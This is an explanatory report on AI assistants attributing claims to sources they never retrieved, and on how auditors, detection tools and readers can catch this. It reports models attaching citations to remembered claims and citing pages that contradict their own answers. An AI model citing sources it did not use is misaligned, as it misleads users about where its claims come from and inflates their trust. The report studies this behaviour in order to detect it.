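The 37.5 per cent figure follows from the definition of an unretrieved attribution, since the assistant never opened the source it named. It suits a reader who wants to know whether the assistant consulted UNEP. A developer trying to stop a model from producing names from memory will find 25 per cent more useful, because it leaves out the case where the model read something that connected the quoted body to the claim. An auditor can publish the three counts instead of choosing between the two figures.

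An auditor should accept second-hand sourcing only if the article credits the same body with the same claim. If the article gives the 631 million figure without mentioning UNEP, the model has added the name itself. Attribution extraction can also be applied to the article to help check this. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) defines a function a(s) that assigns each sentence s to a subset of the article's sources. The definition allows for implied sources, even some that the article never mentions, so an auditor should accept only the explicit ones.

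With only eight attributions, the share that are unmatched moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so a useful measurement has to combine many answers. If one answer has a single unmatched attribution and another has 19 matched ones, the pooled share is 1/20, or 5 per cent, while the average of the two answers' shares is 50 per cent. The pooled share describes the typical attribution, while the average gives every answer equal weight however many sources it names. An answer with no attributions has no share, so the average leaves it out.

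### What gaps in the log do

A missing page makes a retrieved source look unretrieved. If the log omits one of the five pages from named bodies, the stricter share rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent, although the assistant behaved in exactly the same way. More generally, if the log loses the page behind each matched attribution with probability q, the expected measured share is

M = U + q(1 − U)

With U = 0.375 and q = 0.2, M is 0.5. An auditor who knows q can calculate U from M as U = (M − q)/(1 − q). A developer could estimate q by making the assistant open a known set of pages and counting how many are missing from the log.

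This correction assumes that pages disappear independently of one another. Developers have reported cases where all of an answer's metadata is lost, which leaves every attribution in the answer unmatched. The auditor should class such answers as undetermined and report their number. The log also has to cover everything the model could read, including files the user supplied and pages it opened earlier in the conversation.

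A log can also list sources the model never read in full. If a search returns ten pages and the model reads only two, citations to the other eight will still match a log that lists all ten. *Wayfinder*'s rule has this weakness because it accepts any cited document that a tool returned.

### Cited, supported and available

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what language-model agents do and proposed a formal vocabulary for it. An agent here is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search. The survey represents a run as a graph that links documents, steps and claims, and it defines three predicates that an auditor can use. The first states whether a document d was available to the run:

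avail(d) ≡ ∃x. Generate(x, d) ∨ Use(x, d) ∨ external(d)

In words, some step x of the run produced the document, some step received it as input, or it existed before the run and entered the graph from outside. CITED(d, c) holds if the agent declared that document d supports claim c. SUPPORTED(d, c) holds if a person or a model judge examined both and concluded that d supports c. None of these three conditions implies another.

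Wang and colleagues define a citation error as CITED without SUPPORTED. They also define an "attribution gap" as SUPPORTED without CITED, which is unrelated to the page count that Strauss and colleagues call by the same name. They don't name the combination of CITED without avail, but this is the unretrieved attribution. For a source that the answer cites, the possibilities are:

| | Available to the run | Not available to the run |
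|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Sound citation | Accurate recall |
| Doesn't support the claim | Misread or misquoted page | Wrong or invented source |

A test for citation errors finds both cases in the bottom row, but it can't tell them apart and it misses accurate recall. Adding avail separates all four cases.

The definitions need a small adjustment to work this way. A citation in the graph is a link from a document to a claim, so the document must be in the graph for the citation to be recorded. A report that the agent never opened isn't there, so whoever builds the graph would have to add a placeholder for it without marking it as external, because an external document counts as available.

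The survey also describes what logs can't show. Software can log that a step received a document, but even the most detailed log can't show that the document supports a claim, because someone has to read both and decide. A log also can't show that the document affected the answer. To establish that, a researcher has to change or remove the document and rerun the step, or track how information moves through the system. Wang and colleagues therefore advise a developer who wants an auditable agent to spend money on the ability to replay runs, and on a consistent procedure for judging support, before paying for more detailed logs.

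An outside auditor also has to trust the company that holds the log not to have altered it. Wang and colleagues looked at descriptions of systems that record agents' runs and found none that reported signing the records or making later changes detectable.

### Research agents and their own files

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of eight research agent systems and kept the complete record of all 800 runs, including tool calls, code, data and reports. If one of the reports cited a company's web page that the agent had never fetched, the reference would look ordinary to a reader, but someone with the log could find the fault by checking whether the page was among those the agent fetched.

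Across 100 runs per system, Fei and colleagues found what they call "hallucinated evidence and unchecked provenance" in as few as 13 runs (GLM-5.2) and as many as 61 (GPT-5-mini). These counts don't show how often the systems cited sources they never retrieved, because the category combines fabricated literature citations with data of untraceable origin.

The labels came from an agent that could open every file of a run. On a sample of 50 runs, it agreed fairly well with human experts (a kappa of 0.75). A language model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, had a kappa of 0.53 and found 63.5 per cent of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 80.7 per cent for the agent. Access to the files probably explains much of the gap, though the agent also had more structured instructions.

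In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show that a number can appear in the record and still not support the claim it is used for. They traced numbers in papers written by research agents back to the agents' result files, and labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that looked only for the number in the files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed values.

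Matching by organisation can lead to the same mistake. If the assistant opened a UNEP page on plastic pollution and then credited UNEP with a figure for food waste, the name matches but nothing in the log supports the claim. The last step therefore has to compare the claim with the page in the log. If it compared the claim with everything UNEP has published, a figure the model recalled correctly but never retrieved would pass.

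The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built scores how well the words around a number identify a particular result, and compares this with the scores for nearby decoy numbers. It certified 85 claims, of which human annotators judged 78 (92 per cent) traceable. It achieved this precision by certifying only 23 per cent of the claims it evaluated. Annotators could trace most of the rest, 57 per cent in one sample and 72 per cent in another. A language model given the same evidence recovered more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

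An auditor of attributions should not read "not verified" as "false". A name may be unmatched because the model never opened the source, but also because the resolver missed an abbreviation or the log is missing a page.

Current systems do worst at citing pages that support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents on 130 queries and found that for 12 of them, more than 94 per cent of links worked. But among the closed models, between 39 and 77 per cent of citations passed a check of the facts against the linked page. The check was strict, since it failed a citation if the judge was uncertain. More searching lowered the pass rate, which fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

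### Why a match doesn't establish provenance

Suppose the assistant opens UNEP's 2024 report and writes that households waste 631 million tonnes of food. It may have read the figure on the page, or it may have remembered it and cited a page that happened to agree. The sentence, the log and the page are identical in both cases, so comparing them can't show which one happened.

Abbas and colleagues used a substitution test to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. They took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and changed it in the passages. A model that then gives the false value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original has used its memory. If it gives neither value, or both without a clear preference, the case is undecided. In one example, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the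 Bandit* to 1952. The model wrote 1977, the real year, and cited three of the passages for it.

The researchers ran the test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama 3.1, with 800 questions for each model. The B in each model's name stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims from memory (%) | 95% interval | Memory-based claims with a citation (%) | Passage-based claims with a citation (%) |
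|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 4.5 to 9.3 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 6.1 to 11.2 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 6.0 to 11.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 10.4 to 16.9 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 12.6 to 19.4 | 94 | 98 |

The four larger models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so readers can't use the presence of a citation to tell where a claim came from. Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more. The difference between model families was at least as large, with Llama relying on memory at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

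These rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. The rate for the 7B Qwen model was 4.6 per cent when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 per cent when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. The small changes are closest to ordinary use.

Anyone who repeats the study needs to change the passages' titles as well as their text. At first, the researchers changed only the text, so a model could still read the original year in a title. Changing the titles too cut the 7B model's rate from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

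Three annotators who didn't know the automatic labels judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model, and their majority verdict agreed with the labels 83 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that repeated the false value but described it as looking wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as passage-based. Excluding them would raise that model's rate from 13.3 to 20 per cent.

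### Can software tell the difference?

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether software could pick out the memory-based claims without repeating the experiment. They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen memory-based claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen passage-based one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

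| Method | Mean AUROC across six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole answer or sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| Automatic check that a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

The researchers' data only partly fit their explanation of why the support check failed. They call the failure structural, because a remembered claim comes with a citation that agrees with it. But they had replaced the original value in every passage, so the memory-based claims cited passages that contradicted them. For the 7B model, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of 35 memory-based cases and in 96.5 per cent of passage-based ones. A plain text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the support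 checker gave the memory-based claims higher scores on average.

The checkers in this experiment seem to have missed wrong dates. All four were fairly small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and a stronger judge might do better. But in ordinary retrieval, where the passage contains the true figure, even a perfect support check would approve that figure whether the model read it or remembered it.

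The best method runs the model twice, once with the retrieved passages and once without. If the model is already confident of "631" without the passages, adding them changes its predictions very little, and this small change is the warning sign. The method requires the model's token probabilities from both runs, which closed frontier models don't provide. It also requires specifying which value to examine. Scoring every number in the answer instead lowered the AUROC for the 7B model from 0.76 to 0.67.

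A more basic problem is that the method detects whether the model can produce a figure from memory, and a model that can do this may still take the figure from a retrieved passage. The 7B model could produce the value without any passages for 220 claims, but for 191 of them it followed the altered passage.

So few claims are memory-based that a detector of this quality raises too many false alarms. If missing a memory-based claim is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging is worthwhile only when more than 1/(1 + c) of flags are correct. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the highest share any model reached was 0.45. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.25, and flagging would reduce the total harm from errors by about 32 per cent for the largest Qwen model. It would still bring no reduction for three of the other five models.

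### Post-rationalised citations

According to Abbas and colleagues, Wallat and colleagues measured post-rationalised citations by taking a statement that a model had already written, inserting it into a passage that offered no evidence for it, and checking whether the model would cite that passage. It did so for 12 to 57 per cent of citations. The top of that range comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, and the experiment used a single commercial model. It tested whether the model would cite a passage it didn't need, which is slightly different from testing whether the answer came from memory, as the substitution test does.

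van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the mechanism. They asked the model short factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and told it to add "[1]" only if it had used the document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop.

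In one test, researchers asked the model "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it a document stating that Kampala is the capital. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether it had matched "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document. Changing the model's internal values at that word in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question's wording stayed the same. The values at the answer were not among the most decisive, although the researchers had expected them to be the main influence.

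The researchers conclude that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs in parallel with answering. Further tests support this. When they strengthened the components involved by a fifth, more than 90 per cent of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. Weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy.

The explanation fits the substitution results for the same model, in which 94 per cent of memory-based claims had a citation. A passage about *Smokey and the Bandit* still names the film after someone changes the year, so a process that matches names would still cite it. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model and very short documents. On questions that required several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 to only 2.4 per cent.

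Both studies also concern bracketed numbers that come after a claim. A model usually writes "according to UNEP" before it writes the figure, so the mechanism could be different. Researchers could adapt the substitution test by replacing UNEP's name throughout the retrieved pages with another agency's. A model that still wrote "according to UNEP" would be supplying the name from memory.

*TRACER* (2026), a project on provenance in agents that use several kinds of tool, tests citations by removing the evidence. If the citation stays the same, that is one of its listed failures. This test catches some post-rationalised citations, but Abbas and colleagues found removal a weaker test than substitution, because a model that has lost one passage can often find the same figure in another.

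*AgentHeal* avoids the problem by using fictional answer values, each found in exactly one version of a document, so a model can't have learned them in training. If an agent reports one of these values and the request log shows that it opened a document containing it, the match establishes where the value came from. This works only in a test built for the purpose. The real figure for household food waste has been public since 2024, so a model may well have learned it in training.

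## How can it be detected from the text or the model alone?

Without a retrieval log, most readers and outside auditors can't tell whether an assistant opened the report it names. They may still find false attributions by looking up the source, questioning the model about it or examining the answer's wording. People with access to the model's weights can also examine its internal activity.

### Looking up references

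Several research groups released programs in 2026 that search reference lists for invented entries. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteCheck*, describe one that splits each reference into its title, authors, year and identifiers, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). The program then looks for the work in scholarly databases, including Crossref and OpenAlex, and falls back on a web search if they return nothing suitable. To judge whether a record could be the cited work, it scores the similarity of the two titles, a and b:

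sim(a, b) = 100 × (1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|))

Here lev(a, b) is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the titles.

A language model then compares the whole reference with the best record and gives it a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7.25 or more means the reference is exact, and a score below 1.25 means the work is invented. A score in between means the work is real but some details are wrong.

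The program in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks a reference's title, authors, identifier, venue and year against the evidence, and labels the whole reference "fake" if any of them clearly doesn't match. It tolerates ordinary variations, such as a preprint that came out a year before the journal version.

Two other programs allow for uncertainty. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduces CiteTracer, which has a third verdict, "potential", for references that a person should check. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) treats whether a reference is wrong and which work it was meant to cite as separate questions. Its program offers a correction only if the evidence points to exactly one work.

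| Program | Developers | Possible verdicts | Real paper, wrong year | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteCheck | Khajavi and colleagues | Exact, minor error, major error | Minor error | 88.9 |
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | Real, fake | Fake | 94.9 |
| CiteTracer | Li and colleagues | Real, potential, hallucinated | Hallucinated | 97.6 |
| CiteAnchor | Tong and colleagues | Real, fake, with a correction if possible | Fake, with a correction | 95.7 |

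These accuracy figures can't be used to rank the programs, because the tests and the verdicts differ. CiteCheck and CiteTracer sorted references into three groups, and the researchers had altered many of those references. The other two figures come from the same set of 3,356 references from real manuscripts. Since 86 per cent of those were genuine, a program that approved every reference would have scored 86 per cent.

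Wholly invented works are the easiest to catch. CiteCheck scored 98.3 out of 100 on them but 81.7 on real works with wrong details, using a measure that combines how many it caught with how many of its flags were right. Of 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated, CiteTracer labelled 929 as hallucinated and marked the other 28 for checking. That set contained no genuine references, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In a separate test, CiteTracer labelled 34 of 1,023 genuine references as hallucinated, and 69 of 1,015 when it had to read them from a PDF.

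The results also depend on which language model the program uses. When Tong and colleagues reran CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Gemini 3 Flash, the share of fake references it caught fell from 95 to 77 per cent.

### Why "a World Bank report" is harder to check

Suppose an answer credits a figure to "a World Bank report". The phrase includes no title, author or identifier, so a lookup program can search only for the publisher's name. The World Bank publishes so many reports that a real one may well fit the description, and there is no complete register to show that none does.

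When a report has several editions, a program can match even a full title to the wrong one. "Food Waste Index Report 2024" and "Food Waste Index Report 2021" differ by one character out of 28, so CiteCheck's formula scores their similarity at 96. The key messages for the 2024 edition have a longer title, which scores only 68 against the title of the main report. If a database held the 2021 edition and the 2024 key messages but not the 2024 report, the closest title would belong to the wrong edition, and CiteCheck would then compare the years using the wrong record.

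A reference's absence from a database is weak evidence that it is false, even for academic papers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for 1,119 references, some genuine and some false. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database caught 84 per cent of the false ones but also flagged 73 per cent of the genuine ones. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced the share of genuine references flagged to 5 per cent, but it caught just 25 per cent of the false ones, because many of these combined a real title with wrong details. A genuine agency report may never have been in any of these databases, so absence from them would be even weaker evidence that a report is false.

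The checkers' accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well they handle agency reports. CiteTracer sends non-academic sources, such as blog posts and forum threads, to a person for checking, and would plausibly do the same with agency reports. Li and colleagues left non-academic sources out of their synthetic test because they considered them a matter of sorting sources by type. CiteAnchor checks web pages and technical reports by following the address in the reference and comparing the page's title and organisation with those cited. But only 31 of the 423 false references in its benchmark for tracing sources were of this kind, and an attribution in running prose usually has no address to follow.

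Finding a cited source doesn't show that it supports the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had ten models with web search answer 11,200 questions from expert forums. They retrieved the cited pages where they could and used a language model to compare 761,495 citations with those pages. All these pages were real, but 30.6 per cent of the citations distorted the page or had no basis in it. GPT-5 took a high share of its citations, 41.8 per cent, from official institutions, yet 42.3 per cent of all its citations failed this test. These totals don't show whether its citations of official pages failed more or less often than the rest.

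### Asking the model again

Before these programs existed, researchers tried to detect invented references by questioning the model that produced them. In the 2023 study mentioned earlier, Agrawal asked the model several times who had written a given work. Agrawal then prompted a language model to estimate how much the answers overlapped, because simple text matching handled variations in names badly. High overlap suggested that the model had seen the reference in training, while low overlap suggested that it had invented the reference.

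The method needs no database, but its main question, who wrote the document, doesn't work for agency reports. Asked who wrote the *Global Kitchen Waste Atlas*, an invented UNEP report, a model could answer "the UN Environment Programme" every time because that is the obvious answer. A better question would ask for something the title doesn't reveal, such as the month of publication or the main findings. Even then, consistent answers would show only that the model has a stable memory, which could be a mistake it learned from a newspaper.

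Agrawal also asked models directly whether a reference existed. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns this simpler approach, in which a model judges each reference once without looking anything up. Kim and colleagues tested twelve models this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48 per cent of false references and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91 per cent but wrongly flagged 70 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92 per cent and wrongly flagged 16 per cent.

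Many models also treat unfamiliar papers as invented. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76 per cent of those from 2024 and 2025, which were published after its training data ended. A reader who relied on a model's memory to check whether a recent agency report exists would face the same problem.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrongly flagged fewer genuine references but missed more fake ones. Without search, it wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of genuine references in the test by Tong and colleagues, and it detected 26 per cent of the fakes. Search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 70 to 82 per cent in the three-way test by Khajavi and colleagues.

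### Examining the model's activations

A model may have information about a source that doesn't appear in its answers. One way to look for it is with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model (its activations) as it processes a word. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability that the source is invented, and w and b are values that researchers fit to examples they have already checked.

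To build such a probe for attributions, researchers would need a collection of real and invented report names, with the model's activations at the end of each name. They would also have to test the probe on agencies absent from the training examples. Otherwise, it might just learn which agencies appeared more often with invented reports.

Ferrando and colleagues found recognition components for athletes and films, which makes a probe for invented reports plausible. But recognising a film is different from knowing that an agency never published a particular report. UNEP's name is familiar to a model whether or not the report exists, and that familiarity could cause the probe to classify an invented report as known.

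A probe also requires access to the model's activations. The company that runs a closed model has this access, and so does anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer, but someone using an ordinary chat assistant doesn't. An auditor could feed a closed model's answer into an open model and probe the open model instead, but the result would show whether the open model recognised the source, not whether the closed model had invented it.

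Even a perfect probe for invented sources would miss cases where the model names a real report it never retrieved. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the retrieved pages can help catch these cases, but it requires both the pages and the token probabilities.

### Cues in the wording

An answer's wording can at least show when a claim rests on a name alone. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tests whether language models can find passages in news articles that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. One of its nine categories is authority bias, which it defines as a credential that replaces evidence, so quoting an expert doesn't count if the article supports the expert's claim elsewhere.

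This definition is narrower than the usual idea of an appeal to authority. Annotators found authority bias in 12 articles, but only 3 of them had the label "Appeal to Authority" in an earlier dataset that covered the same articles.

Two trained annotators marked up 50 articles, and a third person settled the final labels. Authority bias appeared in 19 articles. The annotators agreed moderately well on which articles contained it (kappa of 0.56) but less well on exactly which words showed it.

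The six language models tested found authority bias in 30 articles on average, but only 19 articles had it, so at least 11 of those 30 were wrong. Across all nine categories, the best model scored 0.22 for locating the relevant passages, while the two annotators scored 0.50 when compared with each other. Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to surface cues. For authority bias, such a cue might be a quoted expert, whether or not the article also gives evidence.

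Chat assistants often answer in only a few sentences, which leaves little room for evidence beyond the attribution itself. Many accurate attributions might therefore count as authority bias under BAIT's definition. A lack of other evidence doesn't show whether the named report is real or invented, but it can help a reader decide which claims to check, because a claim with no other support depends entirely on the named source.

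### How many flags are right?

A detector can catch most false attributions and still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 attributions, of which 5 per cent, or 50, are false. The detector catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attributions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound attributions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
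| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30 per cent. In general, the share of flags that are right is

P = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of attributions that are false, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of sound attributions that it wrongly flags.

Catching every false attribution would raise P, the share of flagged attributions that are false, to only 34 per cent, because the 95 false alarms would remain. Halving the false alarms instead would raise P to 46 per cent. If only 2 per cent of attributions were false, P would fall to 14 per cent with the original detector.

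The flags are still useful for deciding what to check. Someone who checks all 135 will find 40 false attributions, whereas checking 135 attributions chosen at random would turn up about seven. But an auditor who published the number of flags as a count of false attributions would overstate the count nearly threefold.

When fewer references are fake, a smaller share of a detector's flags are right, even if its error rates stay the same. CiteAudit's flags were right 95 per cent of the time on a test set in which 41 per cent of references were fake, but 75 per cent of the time on the manuscripts, where 14 per cent were fake. Most of the drop comes from the smaller share of fakes. At the same error rates, about half its flags would be right if 5 per cent of references were fake. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2 per cent of references were false, 16 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would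 be right, and 4 per cent of GPT-5.1's. They recommend that a person review every flag, since each one amounts to an accusation against a named author.

### What a reader can check

A reader checking one claim can usually do better than an automatic detector by looking for the cited document. The table lists the main checks.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
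| Open the linked page, if there is one | Whether the page supports the claim | Whether the model took the claim from it |
| Look for the report on the organisation's own website | That the report exists, if it turns up | That it doesn't exist, if it doesn't turn up |
| Find the figure in the report, with its year and unit | Whether the report supports the claim | Whether the assistant opened the report |
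| Search for the figure without the organisation's name | Where else the figure appears, perhaps including its original source | Which of those pages the model learned it from |
| Ask the assistant for the exact title, year and page | Details to look up | Whether those details are correct |

Asking an assistant to check its own source doesn't guarantee that it will look the source up. When Shi and colleagues tried several chat assistants through their websites, the assistants didn't reliably carry out a search that the researchers could verify, even when told to. A reply such as "Yes, I have confirmed this" therefore needs a link that the reader can open.

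The most useful check on the food-waste answer is probably to search for "631 million tonnes" without naming UNEP. The answer gives the wrong year, so a search limited to UNEP reports from 2023 could miss the right document. Searching for the figure should turn up the 2024 edition or its key messages, where the reader can confirm the amount and correct the date.

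## What do an unbacked name and an empty panel do to readers' trust?

Most people who read the food-waste answer will not look up the figure. They will judge the answer by what they see on the screen, including the name of a UN agency and perhaps an empty source panel.

Readers who trust UNEP have a reason to believe a figure that an assistant credits to it. If the answer links to UNEP's report, they can check the figure. Without a link, they have the same reason to believe the figure but no quick way to check it, so the attribution could raise their trust in a false claim as easily as in a true one.

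An empty source panel could offset the trust that an unbacked name earns, but only if readers notice the panel, realise that the assistant may have opened no sources, and discount the answer. Even a careful reader can't be sure what an empty panel means, because it can also be empty when the assistant did search but the data went missing.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly with links and numbered citations rather than with agencies named in a sentence.

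### How much trust do citations add?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, chosen at random. The citations were small numbers after the text, and hovering over one showed a web address.

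GPT-4 wrote each answer first, and the website then searched Google for pages that matched it. Readers therefore saw citations to pages the model had not used, which makes the experiment unusually close to hallucinated authority.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation brought nearly all of the increase. The gain was modest, about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation.

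It is also less certain than the paper suggests. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them and some people are simply more trusting than others. When people rather than answers are assigned to groups, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of √D, where

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. Ding and colleagues don't report ρ. They estimate that citations add 0.394 points after adjusting for background, with a standard error of 0.091. If ρ is 0.3, the corrected standard error is about 0.17 and the effect is still significant. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.21 and the effect is just short of significant.

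A much larger experiment also found an increase. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. One group saw the answers with their original clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

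References raised the trust score by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. Li and Aral tested the result by randomly reshuffling people between the groups 500 times, a method that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person. The effect on trust remained significant (p = 0.03).

References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. The effect was significant for three of the nine questions (inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police) but not for vaccines, healthcare or climate change, topics on which a chat assistant might well name an international agency.

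### Irrelevant, broken and misleading references

If readers trusted citations because they had checked them, bad citations would lose most of their effect. Ding and colleagues tested this by giving some participants links taken at random from other people's questions. Random links scored 0.268 points lower than relevant ones.

According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random. But random citations had an advantage of only 0.126 points (0.394 minus 0.268) over no citations. The paper includes no test of that difference, which may well be indistinguishable from zero. When people had hovered over a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, but the difference was not significant.

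In the larger experiment, Li and Aral replaced one reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant link and left the others alone. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not significant. They conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

That conclusion is too broad, because participants saw one bad link among good ones rather than a list of invented sources. The evidence against a large fall in trust is also stronger for broken links than for irrelevant ones. The margin of error for broken links excludes a fall as large as 0.091 points, the whole benefit of having references. A fall of 0.091 points remains possible for irrelevant links, where the estimate is −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066.

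Few participants were in a position to notice a bad link. The group with references made only 0.33 more clicks per page than the group without them, counting clicks anywhere on the page. Even if every extra click was on a reference, that is only about one reference click for every three answers.

In one of the unaltered answers, Google's system was asked about government policy to fight inflation and recommended higher spending and lower taxes. Those are remedies for deflation, and the article it cited was called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The title alone could have alerted a reader to the mistake, yet inflation was one of the three subjects on which references significantly raised trust.

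Votes on the comparison site Search Arena follow a similar pattern, with irrelevant citations attracting almost as many extra votes as supporting ones.

References can also make an invented event look real. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked Gemini about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place. Gemini described the summit, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources. Those sources covered subjects that might have come up at such a summit, such as AI regulation, but not the summit itself.

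Three academic researchers evaluated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Across the study, they tended to take a large number of references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were relevant. The paper doesn't report how they judged the summit answer. With so few evaluators and no comparison group, the study can't show how common this mistake is, but the evaluators worked on AI and knew they were supposed to look for errors.

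### Trusting an answer and acting on it

Readers can rate an answer highly and still reject it, so a study of reliance has to record what they do with the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with three links, and half came with an explanation, in every combination. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

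The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Agreement without links (%) | Agreement with links (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Correct, with explanation | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8 | 76.9 |

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers and slightly raised agreement with correct ones. The rise was not significant by itself, but the contrast between correct and wrong answers was. Agreement with wrong answers was high overall because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

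Fewer people accepted wrong answers when links were present, which looks more encouraging than the trust experiments, but the links did not make people more cautious. On wrong answers without an explanation, people's confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when links were present, and their rating of Theta's justification rose from 2.81 to 3.90.

The benefit of links probably came from the people who read the linked pages. When Theta was wrong, most people who clicked a link still gave the wrong answer, but they were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click and 20 per cent when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

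An invented or unretrieved source can't offer this benefit, because there is no page to contradict the claim. The closest match in the table is an answer with an explanation but no links. When these answers were wrong, people accepted 82.8 per cent of them, the highest figure in the table. The comparison is loose, since the explanations gave facts and reasoning and did not have to name an agency.

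### How often do people open a source?

A link protects only the readers who use it, and most don't.

| Study | What counted as checking | Answers or visits checked (%) | People who checked at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8 | 42 |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a link | 26 | 39 |
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in Google's AI summary | About 1 | Not comparable |

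For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to those without one.

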